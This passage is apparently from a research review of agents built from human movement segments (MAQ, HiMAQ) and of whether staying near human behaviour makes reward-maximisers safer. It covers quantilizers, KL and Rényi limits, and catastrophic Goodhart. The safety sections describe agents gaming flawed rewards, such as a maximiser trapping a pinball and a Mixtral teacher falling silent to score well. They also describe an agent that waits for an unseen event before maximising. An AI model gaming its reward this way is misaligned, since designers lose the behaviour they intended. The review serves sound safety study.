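The learning algorithm fixes this by estimating the value of what comes next. Tamassia and colleagues give the usual rule for options, and the same logic applies to macro actions. After each segment, the algorithm moves its estimate for the chosen code towards

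$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i \;+\; \gamma^{H} \max_{k'} Q(s_{t+H}, k')$$

where $Q(s,k)$ is the return that the agent expects after choosing code $k$ in state $s$. The algorithms that Guo and colleagues used differ in the details, but all of them estimate later reward in some such way. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the grip is worth 10 × 0.99⁴⁵, or 6.4, so the agent prefers it.

The exponent on $\gamma$ affects how much the agent hurries. A reward at the end of the 22nd segment keeps 14% of its value if the program discounts at every step, but 80% if it discounts only once per choice. Guo and colleagues' notation fits either method. If their programs discounted once per choice, some of their agents' unhurried pace came from weaker discounting rather than from the human movements.

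### HiMAQ's two codebooks

Luqman and colleagues argue that a single codebook is too coarse because it loses detail within a movement. Reaching for an object, for example, involves a broad approach, a fine alignment and a controlled contact, which would all share one code. Their 2026 method, HiMAQ (hierarchical macro action quantization), adds a larger codebook of *subaction* codes. With RLPD and IQL, HiMAQ uses 64 subaction codes and 16 *action* codes.

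HiMAQ's subaction and action codebooks both describe the same nine-step segment, but the subaction codebook describes it more finely. The name "subaction" is slightly misleading, because a subaction is not a part of a movement. HiMAQ replaces the encoder's output with the nearest subaction code, replaces that code with the nearest action code, and gives the action code and the state to the decoder.

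Using two lookups can give a different result from using one. Suppose codes are single numbers, with action codes at 0 and 6 and subaction codes at 2.5 and 5. An encoder output of 3.2 is closer to 6 than to 0, so a single lookup would give 6. HiMAQ first replaces 3.2 with 2.5, then maps 2.5 to 0. Segments that share a subaction code therefore share an action code too. HiMAQ's loss has the same three kinds of term as MAQ's, with a codebook term and a commitment term for each lookup.

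When HiMAQ's agent practises, its policy picks one of the 64 subaction codes. The decoder receives only the action code, so subaction codes that lead to the same action code produce exactly the same movement. The agent therefore never has more than 16 different movements in any state, the same as with MAQ, although Luqman and colleagues say that a larger subaction codebook gives the policy finer control. Any advantage must come from better-placed action codes or from the effect of the 64 choices on learning.

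One such effect would be a bias towards certain movements. Suppose that 12 subaction codes lead to one movement and two lead to another. An agent that chooses codes at random makes the first movement six times as often. SAC gives the agent a bonus for varying its choices, and with this bonus the bias persists after training. The probability of a movement is proportional to $n\,e^{Q/\lambda}$, where $n$ is the number of subaction codes that lead to it and $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. An agent under a KL penalty follows the same formula with human probabilities in place of $n$. If more subaction codes lead to common human movements, HiMAQ mildly biases the agent towards them. This is speculative, but it would explain how extra codes could help without adding movements.

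### Why HiMAQ recycles unused codes

Training moves only the codes that a lookup selects. The codes start in random positions, and one that is never the nearest to any input stays where it started, unused. In HiMAQ, the action codes learn only from the subaction codes in use.

Luqman and colleagues therefore check the codebooks after every five passes through the data. They replace any subaction code used fewer than three times and any action code not used at all. New subaction codes come from encoder outputs and new action codes from selected subaction codes, which are the points each codebook is supposed to cover.

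Unused codes can also make an agent less human-like. With a single codebook, the policy can select any code, including one the encoder never used. The decoder was never trained to turn that code into a human movement, so it could output almost anything.

### What the restriction guarantees

In each state, the agent can choose from at most 16 movements, each produced by a network trained to reconstruct segments of human movement. This does not guarantee that a person has made, or would make, a given movement.

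The decoder is trained with squared error, so it can average different movements that start from the same state and share a code. Averaging may also help, since it should smooth out some of the random noise in the Adroit recordings.

The agent can also use a code in the wrong state. Luo and colleagues observe that a dataset often contains only a few plausible options for each state, but a MAQ policy can choose any code in any state. If the demonstrators made a certain reaching movement only when the door was shut, the agent can still select the code for that movement when the door is open, and the decoder then has to extrapolate. The same problem arises when practice takes the hand into positions that no demonstrator reached. Luo and colleagues warn that new data from practice might invalidate a learned codebook. MAQ agents practise for a million steps with a codebook based on 22 demonstrations.

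The restriction also does not cover the order of the segments, so it would not stop a hand from repeatedly gripping and releasing the handle. The joins between segments may also be abrupt. The decoder receives the joint angles, so it can start a segment from the hand's current posture, but the state in the door task does not include joint speeds. For a given code and posture, the decoder therefore produces the same next nine actions whether the hand is swinging left or right.

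The agent cannot react between joins. If the hammer slips just after the first action of a nine-step segment, the hand still performs the other eight. A slip at a random point leaves four more actions on average. An option in Sutton, Precup and Singh's sense, or a controller that planned again after every step, could respond at once. Guo and colleagues accept slower reactions in return for longer stretches of uninterrupted human movement. Some lag is arguably realistic because people also take time to react, although their delay does not depend on their position in a fixed-length segment.

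Restricting the agent to human movements most reliably excludes movements that are missing from the demonstrations. A set of actions learned from slow, careful movements is unlikely to include fast, violent ones. The agent can save time by choosing useful segments and skipping pauses, but it cannot speed a segment up. This helps explain why the hammer task's time limit causes such trouble for agents built from human movements. A larger reward will not give the agent a movement that no demonstrator made, even if the task needs it. Dadashi and colleagues acknowledge that any such set of actions may exclude the best policy.

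### Comparison with a KL penalty

| Situation | KL penalty | Menu of human segments |
|---|---|---|
| An inhuman movement earns a large reward | The agent uses it if the anchor gives it any probability and the reward is high enough | Unavailable unless the decoder produces it |
| A movement is rare among people | It costs more than a common one | It costs the same as a common one |
| A designer multiplies all rewards by ten | The agent departs further from people | The menu stays the same |
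| The agent faces a situation that no demonstrator did | It can learn a new action | It can use only what the decoder produces |

Suppose one code makes the hand grasp the handle, another makes it push, and people grasp nine times out of ten. An agent that maximises reward over these codes will push every time if pushing earns even slightly more reward. Under a KL penalty with $\lambda = 1$, the agent in the earlier door example pushed only 15% of the time. A menu of codes therefore suits the membership definition of human-likeness, and a penalty suits the distribution definition.

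Designers can combine the two. With continuous actions, an algorithm usually has to estimate the KL divergence from samples. With 16 codes, it can calculate the divergence exactly by adding up 16 terms, which is one of the main reasons Luo and colleagues turned actions into codes. They show that the best policy under a limit on the divergence has the same form as under a KL penalty, with the demonstrators' use of each code as the anchor. They derive this from IQL, so the version of MAQ that uses IQL is probably already pulled somewhat towards the demonstrators' choices, at least while it learns from recordings.

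An agent with both restrictions would grasp and push in roughly the same proportions as people do, adjusted for reward. It would also be less affected by the anchor's errors about very rare actions. For example, if no code produces a backhanded push, the clone cannot assign it any probability.

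## What the experiments with human-derived actions found

Guo and colleagues tested MAQ on the four Adroit tasks, using 22 demonstrations of each task for training and keeping three for testing. They trained three algorithms (IQL, SAC and RLPD) with and without MAQ, plus a behavioural clone for comparison. Each reinforcement-learning agent practised for a million steps, and the IQL agents first trained on recordings for another million. The researchers ran everything three times from different random starting points.

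HiMAQ's developers repeated this design in 2026. Their reruns of the older agents gave slightly worse results than the published ones, so they compared HiMAQ with the published figures, which puts HiMAQ at a disadvantage.

The table gives averages over the four tasks. The state DTW score is 0 for a random agent and 1 for the test demonstrations.

| Algorithm | Success, alone | With MAQ | With HiMAQ | State DTW, alone | With MAQ | With HiMAQ |
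|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 11% | – | – | 0.16 | – | – |
| IQL | 14% | 39% | 68% | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SAC | 19% | 28% | 32% | −0.49 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| RLPD | 68% | 52% | 61% | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

RLPD alone succeeded often but was barely closer to people than a random agent. Adding MAQ made it much more similar to the demonstrators but lowered its success rate by 16 points, while adding HiMAQ lowered it by only seven. HiMAQ+IQL, the best restricted agent, matched the 68% average success rate of RLPD, the best unrestricted agent, with a score of 0.67.

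These averages include the pen task, whose recordings come from a trained agent. The overall pattern is the same without pen. RLPD has 70% success and a score of −0.02, MAQ+RLPD has 55% and 0.57, and HiMAQ+RLPD has 60% and 0.62. The clone's success rate falls to 1% and its score to 0.04, because nearly all its successes were on pen.

### The cost depends on the algorithm

| Success rate | IQL | MAQ+IQL | HiMAQ+IQL | RLPD | MAQ+RLPD | HiMAQ+RLPD |
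|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 16% | 93% | 95% | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Hammer | 1% | 0% | 87% | 100% | 56% | 62% |
| Pen | 40% | 42% | 66% | 62% | 42% | 64% |
| Relocate | 0% | 20% | 23% | 14% | 17% | 23% |

IQL alone seldom opened the door, but MAQ gave it coordinated movements that opened it. RLPD could already open the door and drive in the nail, so restricting it to human movements could help it less and hurt it more. About two-thirds of RLPD's drop in performance under MAQ came from the hammer task, where the time limit is less than half the average length of a demonstration, and most of the rest came from the pen task.

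The size of the loss on the hammer task is uncertain because MAQ+RLPD's three runs averaged 56% success with a standard deviation of 37 points. The worst run must have succeeded in at most about 34% of attempts and the best in at least 77%. MAQ+SAC was even less consistent on the door task, where its 56% average included at least one run that almost never opened the door.

MAQ+RLPD also differs from RLPD in more than its actions. Guo and colleagues built it by extending their MAQ+SAC program, and it uses a different batch size and a different learning rate for the network that estimates future reward. These changes may explain some of the difference in success. Access to demonstrations probably explains little of it, since both agents draw half of their training data from recordings in the published settings.

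### More time for the hammer

Guo and colleagues tested whether the time limit was to blame by raising it from 200 steps to 450. MAQ+RLPD's success rate on hammer rose from 56% to 72%, as one would expect if the agent had been running out of time. But the 16-point gain is small compared with the spread between runs, and they give no spread for the new figure. The new limit is also still slightly below the average number of steps the demonstrators took.

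All four raw distances from the demonstrations rose, although the paper describes human-likeness as maintained. The state DTW distance rose from 579 to 648 and the action DTW distance from 529 to 637. Longer attempts may account for some of this, but the Wasserstein distance, which does not grow with the number of steps, also rose by 19% for states and 25% for actions. MAQ+RLPD remained much closer to the demonstrations than plain RLPD, whose state DTW distance was 846.

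### How much the length of a segment matters

Guo and colleagues' experiment with MAQ+RLPD only partly supports the claim in their presentation slides that longer action sequences are more human-like. The table shows results for some of the lengths they tried, averaged over the four tasks, with plain RLPD for comparison.

| Steps per segment | Success | State DTW | Action DTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RLPD, no codebook | 68% | 0.10 | 0.34 |
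| 1 | 25% | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 38% | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 40% | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 52% | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Most of the resemblance to people appears with segments of just one step. At that length, the agent picks one of a few learned actions, much as in the earlier work by Luo and colleagues. Its state score is already 0.46, but its success rate drops from 68% to 25%. Lengthening the segments to nine steps raises the success rate by 27 points and the state score by only 0.10.

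A plausible reason is that an agent can string single human-like actions together into a movement that makes no progress, whereas nine consecutive steps from one decoded segment are more likely to move the hand somewhere useful.

Six steps scored slightly higher than nine on three of the four similarity measures, though by no more than 0.02. Guo and colleagues nonetheless report that nine steps gave the highest similarity as well as the highest success. HiMAQ's developers tried longer segments, and success peaked at nine steps (61%) and fell to 56% at twelve. The number of codes mattered less for similarity, which changed little between codebooks of 8, 16 and 32.

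### Fewer and worse demonstrations

Human recordings are expensive, so it matters how many MAQ needs. Guo and colleagues trained MAQ+RLPD on parts of the demonstration set, choosing either at random or by taking the demonstrations with the lowest reward. Every demonstration ended in success, so a low reward probably indicates a slow or roundabout one. Averaging their results over the four tasks gives these success rates:

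| Share of demonstrations | Chosen at random | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 52% |
| 75% | 43% | 37% |
| 50% | 38% | 27% |
| 25% | 24% | 19% |

They conclude that success is stable across demonstrations of varying quality, citing pen as an example, but even on pen, success fell from 42% to about 20% with a quarter of the data. On door, it fell from 93% to 48% with a random quarter and to 3% with the lowest-reward quarter. A quarter of the training set is only five or six recordings, which may not include a reliable way of turning the door handle.

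Similarity was less affected. The door agent trained on the lowest-reward three-quarters of the demonstrations was closer to the test demonstrations than the one trained on the full set, with a state DTW distance of 240 instead of 302. In the hammer task, the worst quarter of the demonstrations led to 51% success, while every other subset led to between 23% and 33%. Given how much the hammer runs varied, this is more likely to be noise than a benefit of bad demonstrations.

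### Where HiMAQ's gains come from

HiMAQ's agent has no more movements to choose from than MAQ's, so either the movements are better or the extra codes help it learn. Two experiments in the HiMAQ paper help separate these explanations.

One experiment kept the trained codebooks and decoder of HiMAQ+RLPD, so the available movements were the same, but had the policy choose directly among the 16 action codes. Success fell from 61% to 51% and the state DTW score from 0.62 to 0.58, close to MAQ's 52% and 0.56. So the 16 movements were apparently little better than MAQ's, and most of the gain came from having the policy choose among 64 codes.

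In the other experiment, they gave the decoder the subaction code instead of the action code, so the agent had up to 64 different movements. Success fell to 52% and the state score to 0.53, although the change should have helped if MAQ's problem was a lack of fine detail. This result counts against the idea that more varied movements explain HiMAQ's results, but the comparison is less direct because this variant required new codebooks and a new decoder.

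The results also depend heavily on the number of subaction codes. With 32 codes, HiMAQ+RLPD succeeded in 44% of attempts and scored 0.53, both worse than MAQ. It exceeded MAQ's success rate only with 64 codes. On hammer, HiMAQ+IQL's success rate rose from 27% with 32 codes to 87% with 64, and this one task accounts for three-quarters of its average gain over MAQ+IQL. For SAC, more codes made the results worse, and the developers used 16. They picked the best setting for each algorithm from the same results they report, which tends to make the method look better than it is.

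HiMAQ+RLPD leads MAQ+RLPD by only nine points in success and 0.06 in state score. With three runs on each of four tasks, the standard errors of these differences are roughly six points and 0.05, so the leads may reflect variation between runs. HiMAQ+IQL's 29-point lead over MAQ+IQL in success is far too large to attribute to such variation.

### When an agent scores higher than people

MAQ+IQL never drove in the nail in the hammer task, yet it scored 0.64 for states, even though states include information about the nail. HiMAQ+IQL usually drove the nail in but scored only 0.04 higher.

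The training demonstrations are a useful check because people produced them on the same equipment as the test demonstrations, except in the pen task. The table gives state DTW distances from the test demonstrations; lower is closer.

| Compared with the test demonstrations | Door | Hammer | Pen | Relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training demonstrations | 285 | 643 | 766 | 349 |
| MAQ+IQL | 267 | 595 | 738 | 444 |
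| MAQ+SAC | 284 | 607 | 727 | 579 |
| MAQ+RLPD | 302 | 579 | 740 | 565 |

On hammer and pen, all three MAQ agents came closer to the human test demonstrations than the human training demonstrations did, including the agent that never drove in the nail on hammer. On door, MAQ+IQL also came closer, and MAQ+SAC came equally close.

Part of the explanation may be that MAQ's decoder tends to average similar movements, which distance measures favour. Length may also contribute, because a hammering attempt stops after 200 steps and leaves fewer steps to match than a 450-step demonstration. The Wasserstein distance for states fits this account reasonably well. By that measure, the training demonstrations were closer than every MAQ agent on door, pen and relocate. On hammer, MAQ+IQL and MAQ+RLPD were ahead by only about 4%.

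If the training demonstrations were an agent, their average state DTW score would be 0.62, the same as HiMAQ+RLPD's and slightly below MAQ+IQL's. People therefore score roughly 0.6, and differences between agents above that level are very weak evidence of which is more human-like. The exception is Relocate, where the training demonstrations would score 0.71, well above MAQ+RLPD's 0.27 and HiMAQ+IQL's 0.54, so the agents have room to improve.

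The human baseline, which sets the top of the scale, may also be wrong. It is a third too low if it includes each test demonstration's zero distance from itself. The published baselines are 68%, 72%, 73% and 58% of the distance between training and test demonstrations on the four tasks, which is consistent with this error but does not confirm it. A correction would not change the order of the agents on any task, but it would raise MAQ+RLPD's hammer score from 0.68 to about 1.8, on a scale where 1 is supposed to mean human.

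The published tables combine all attempts and average over all the test demonstrations. More informative figures should be easy to produce. Guo and colleagues released an evaluation program that, according to its documentation, records similarity separately for successful and failed attempts, as well as the distance to the nearest human demonstration.

### Two studies with judges

Guo and colleagues ran a paired test with 19 judges, and HiMAQ's developers ran a similar one with 22. The table shows how often each agent fooled the judges, where chance is 50%.

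| Agent | 19 judges | 22 judges |
|---|---|---|
| HiMAQ+RLPD | – | 43% |
| HiMAQ+IQL | – | 38% |
| HiMAQ+SAC | – | 34% |
| MAQ+RLPD | 39% | 37% |
| MAQ+SAC | 34% | 33% |
| MAQ+IQL | 32% | 32% |
| RLPD | 24% | 25% |
| Cloning | 24% | 24% |
| SAC | 19% | 18% |
| IQL | 13% | 13% |

Both groups of judges found the agents built from human movements harder to detect than the others. The seven agents that appeared in both studies fooled almost exactly the same share of judges each time. Results from samples of this size would usually differ more, so the close agreement does not show that the figures are precise.

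In their slides, Guo and colleagues call a MAQ agent "nearly indistinguishable from humans". MAQ+RLPD fooled judges in 39% of 76 judgements, which is just within the range that guessing could produce. But the three MAQ agents together fooled judges in 35% of 228 judgements, which is too far below 50% for guessing to be a likely explanation. HiMAQ+RLPD's 43% comes from about 53 judgements, if the developers spread the trials evenly over ten agents. The margin of error is then about 13 points, so the result is consistent both with judges guessing and with judges detecting the agent 70% of the time.

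The judges' answers match the similarity scores on the broad split between restricted and unrestricted agents, but less closely on the order within each group. HiMAQ+IQL has a higher state DTW score than HiMAQ+RLPD but fooled fewer people. IQL scores far above SAC but fooled fewer people, although judges preferred IQL when they compared agents with each other.

The pen results complicate this picture because judges on that task were choosing between two machines. Every agent in the first study fooled judges most often on pen. HiMAQ's developers report that the strongest agents came close to 50% on it, which they take to mean that the movements are nearly indistinguishable from a human demonstration. Across the three tasks with real people, MAQ+RLPD must have fooled judges less than 39% of the time in the first study.

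The judges' favourites support the same conclusion. In a later part of the first study, Guo and colleagues worked out which player each judge found most human-like. On pen, six judges favoured MAQ+IQL, five favoured plain RLPD and only two favoured the supposed human. On hammer and relocate, where the demonstrators were people, the human came first, with five and six votes respectively.

### Why 71% became 48%

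That later part was a ranking test, in which judges saw two clips and chose the more human-like one, even if both came from agents. Clips of people won 74% of their comparisons and clips of MAQ+RLPD won 71%. This result is the main support for the claim that the two are comparable. When HiMAQ's developers ran their own ranking test, MAQ+RLPD won only 48%.

An agent's win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its comparisons with four weak agents and half its comparisons with three strong ones. Its overall rate is about 73%. Without the weak agents, its rate drops to 50%, although its behaviour has not changed. The first test included IQL, RLPD, the clone and SAC, which won 14% of its comparisons. The second test focused on agents built from human movements.

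The human clips kept most of their advantage against this stronger field and won 71%, followed by HiMAQ+RLPD with 54%. The gap between people and the best agent grew from three points in the first test to 17, so the near-tie in that test was probably due in large part to weak opponents that both could beat.

### Which clips the judges saw

Judges reacted to whether an agent failed as well as to how it moved. In the first study, one wrote of a baseline agent's hammer clip, "It threw the hammer." HiMAQ's developers likewise report that judges could often tell SAC-based agents weren't human because they failed. The demonstrators always succeeded, so an agent that fails can look inhuman for reasons unrelated to how it moves. But failure was not always decisive. On hammer, four judges ranked MAQ+IQL as the most human-like player and five chose the real person, even though MAQ+IQL never drove in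 the nail in the published tests.

The choice of clips therefore matters a great deal. HiMAQ's developers recorded 25 attempts by each agent at each task, ranked them by a mixture of success and human-likeness, and drew each clip at random from the best five. They applied this rule to every agent, but it helps some more than others. HiMAQ+RLPD succeeds at relocating the ball in 23% of attempts, or about six in 25, so all of its best five could be successes. The clone succeeds about once in 75 attempts, so its best five would usually include no successes.

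Guo and colleagues do not report how they chose their clips. HiMAQ's developers say their survey closely followed the earlier one, so the first study may have used a similar filter. In the second study, at least, the 43% applies only to HiMAQ+RLPD's best fifth of attempts, and a person who watched all 25 would probably find it easier to recognise as a machine.

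## Whether staying close to human behaviour makes a reward-maximiser safer

Some researchers keep an agent close to human behaviour for the sake of safety rather than appearance. Their argument has three premises:

1. A reward leaves out some of what its designers care about, so the highest-scoring behaviour may do harm.
2. What people ordinarily do on the task is mostly harmless.
3. An agent that stays near ordinary human behaviour does little more harm than people do.

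The first premise is the least controversial, as the door and driving rewards illustrate. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call the score the agent receives the *proxy reward* and what the designers really want the *true reward*.

Whether the second premise holds depends on which people the agent imitates and on their circumstances. The anchor in the 2026 driving study came from experts who drove Waymo's cars by hand, whereas a sample of all drivers would include some who were drunk. Some behaviour is also harmless only because people act one at a time. One investor who sells in a panic barely moves the market, but a program that does the same in a million accounts could cause a crash.

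Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, which depends on what "near" means. The driving results partly support this premise, since the anchored agents caused fewer collisions but left the road more often.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a kind of agent, the *quantilizer*, that provably satisfies a version of the third premise. It ranks actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The actions can be weighted by how likely a person is to take them. With that weighting, a quantilizer imitates people when $q$ is 1 and approaches a maximiser limited to actions people take as $q$ approaches 0.

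To build one, list the actions from best to worst and keep those at the top until their human probabilities add up to $q$. Dividing these probabilities by $q$ makes them add up to 1 again. If $P_H(a)$ is the probability that a person takes action $a$ and $P_A(a)$ is the probability that the agent does, then

$$P_A(a) \le \frac{P_H(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

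$$\sum_a P_A(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P_H(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the human level. The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful.

With $q = 0.01$, the factor is 100. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common ways to do a task, and the one with the highest reward is disastrous. A person picks it once in 10,000 attempts, the quantilizer once in 100, and a maximiser every time.

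MIRI adds that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this guarantee. If no action may become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is among people, an agent gets the most reward by raising the probability of the best actions to that limit and never taking the rest.

A KL penalty sets no such limit. In the earlier door example, an agent under a KL penalty used a backhanded push 17% of the time, about 170,000 times the one-in-a-million probability its anchor gave that push. The agent's KL divergence from the anchor was only 3.5. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would use the push with a probability of at most one in 10,000.

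### What the bound leaves out

The bound multiplies the human rate of harm, so it is reassuring only if that rate is very low. The rate must include every kind of harm. A thousand kinds of accident, each with a chance of one in a million, have a combined chance of about one in a thousand. With $q = 0.01$, the bound is then one accident in ten attempts.

Repeated choices are a more serious problem. Suppose a driver decides ten times in a row whether to accelerate, and crashes only by accelerating every time. If people accelerate half the time at each step, they crash once in 1,024 attempts. An agent that picks from the faster half of the options at each step always accelerates, so it always crashes, even though it is never more than twice as likely as people to make any single choice. If it instead picked from the top half of complete ten-step plans, it would crash once in 512 attempts. But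 it would then have to rank whole plans and reliably estimate how likely people are to follow each one.

The bound also ignores benefits that the reward leaves out. Suppose half of a doctor's decisions do 1,000 units of good that the reward misses and half do 1,000 units of harm, so that the hidden effects cancel out. If the reward happens to favour the harmful half, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ keeps all the harm and loses all the good. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's bound to such cases. If the hidden effects of human actions average at least $-k$, and no action has a hidden benefit above $b$, the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most

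$$\frac{k}{q} + \frac{(1-q)\,b}{q}$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $k = 1$, the limit is 100 if there are no hidden benefits and 1,090 if hidden benefits can be as large as 10. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards.

| Task | Proxy reward | What the designer wanted | What the maximiser did |
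|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Stay up and move forwards | Leaned forwards and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between bumpers |

Each quantilizer imitated only the highest-scoring fraction of human recordings. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximiser on all three tasks. However, only the Hopper quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better than an agent that imitated all the recordings, and on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Small samples may partly explain this, since 1% of the recordings is about 38 for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball. The entry *Quantilization* on the online forum LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical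 tool than a practical design.

### When the model of people is unsure

In practice, an agent has only a learned model of people, and the bound is calculated from that model, including its mistakes. If people never take a certain harmful action but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may take it as often as one time in ten.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a similar objection to KL limits. Training an imitator makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, and the limit keeps KL(agent ‖ imitator) small, but KL(agent ‖ people) can still be infinite. Suppose people never take some action, while the imitator and the agent both take it 1% of the time. The three divergences are then 0.01, 0 and infinity.

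Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe how people act, and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps:

1. For any program that fits people's past behaviour, a slightly longer one predicts the same behaviour until some new event happens, and reward-maximising behaviour afterwards.
2. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so past data cannot distinguish them.
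3. The imitator must therefore give the longer program some weight. If it is 20 bits longer, for example, it gets about a millionth of the shorter one's weight.
4. An agent can wait for the event and then maximise reward. This costs it a KL divergence of at most about 14, however long it continues.

Recording more human behaviour barely helps, because even a longer record leaves out simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the record grows, the simplest event yet to occur becomes more complex extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

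An experiment with the language model Mixtral tested part of this argument. Mixtral played a teacher talking to a student and was trained by reinforcement learning to get positive replies, scored from 0 to 1. Its KL divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 over the whole conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5. With the limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student also said nothing. Much of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, the original model would also have stayed silent, so the teacher could continue with almost no further divergence.

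A KL divergence of 10 is enough to make an event with a probability of about one in 22,000 certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who behaves like this, so the agent's behaviour was probably further from that of real people than from that of the model of people. Another language model judged the original teacher better than the one with a KL limit of 20 in 89% of comparisons. Lengthening the conversation under the same total limit did not make silence less frequent.

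Nobody can build the ideal imitator in the theorem. The experiment produced a teacher that was rude but not dangerous, and it did not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is usually simple to describe. The concern about uncertainty still seems relevant to real agents, because the predictions of a clone trained on 30 minutes of driving must be uncertain in most emergencies, where a safety guarantee would matter most.

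Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator that keeps several plausible models of people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks for help with the remaining probability. The table shows this for two models of a person at a door.

| | Grasp | Push | Backhanded push | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | – |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – |
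| Pessimistic imitator | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

If one of the plausible models is correct, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. A KL limit relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to people. Using the imitator would also restore the quantilizer's bound, because $1/q$ times a low estimate is no more than $1/q$ times the true human probability. Requests for help become rarer over time, but no one has a practical way to compute such an imitator for a large model.

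### Reward errors with very large values

A KL limit can fail even when the model of people is perfect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose an agent behaves like people except that it occasionally seeks an outcome with a reward above some large number $t$. If it does so with probability $10/t$, these outcomes add at least 10 to its average reward. The table compares the KL divergence from people when the human chance of a reward above $t$ is $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed) and when it is $1/t^3$ (heavy-tailed). The last column gives a different measure of distance for the heavy-tailed case.

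| $t$ | How often the agent seeks it | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Order-2 Rényi, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

With a heavy tail, the agent can get the same extra reward with almost no increase in KL divergence by seeking rarer and more extreme outcomes. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the true value does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The theorem shows that optimisation can fail to improve the true value, but despite the name, it does not show that the agent must do great harm.

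"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that loosening the KL penalty can raise the true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the reward's error is light-tailed and independent of it. The paper acknowledges that independence probably fails in practice. The two language reward models it tested looked mostly light-tailed. In a search for text that one of the models would overrate, producing the best example 1% of the time would have added 13.35 to the KL divergence but only 0.026 to the reward.

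This failure can occur only when rewards can become extremely large, so it does not apply to the sparse door reward, which never exceeds 10 per step. Designers can also limit the reward, as in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), which describes a reward between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues warn that limits can create new errors. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

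Quantilizers limit how much more likely extreme outcomes become. At $t = 1{,}000$, the agent in the table makes these outcomes ten million times as likely as they are among people, while a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ makes them at most 100 times as likely. This bounds the quantilizer's harm, but the reward can still stop helping it choose better actions. Kwa and colleagues also analysed picking at random from actions whose reward exceeds a threshold, which is how a quantilizer works. If the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually yields actions no better than the human average.

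### Measuring closeness differently

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, reply to Kwa and colleagues by replacing KL divergence with *Rényi divergence*. For an order $\alpha$ above 1, it is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln \sum_a P_H(a)\left(\frac{P_A(a)}{P_H(a)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Higher orders of Rényi divergence put more weight on actions that the agent takes much more often than people do. In the table above, the order-2 divergence rises as the KL divergence falls. At infinite order, Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the agent's probability of taking an action and the human probability, and a quantilizer limits this ratio.

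Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward from growing without bound for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. They reach a similar result for *best-of-n*, which draws $n$ responses from a model and uses the one with the highest reward. A response must be drawn before it can be chosen, so best-of-n makes any response at most $n$ times as likely as it is under the model. Choosing the best of 100 therefore has the same harm bound as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$.

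Zhang and colleagues also trained a small chat model on a reward they had deliberately made heavy-tailed. Its scores on the training reward and on a stronger reward model rose together more consistently with higher-order Rényi penalties than with a KL penalty. The proofs bound how far the proxy reward can rise but do not show that the true reward improves.

Laidlaw and colleagues do give a guarantee for the true reward. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation $\rho$ above 0 over the states and actions of a base policy, such as a model of human behaviour. They measure distance by chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, which is closely related to order-2 Rényi divergence. If gains over the base policy are in standard deviations, splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an unrelated part gives

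$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}}{\rho}$$

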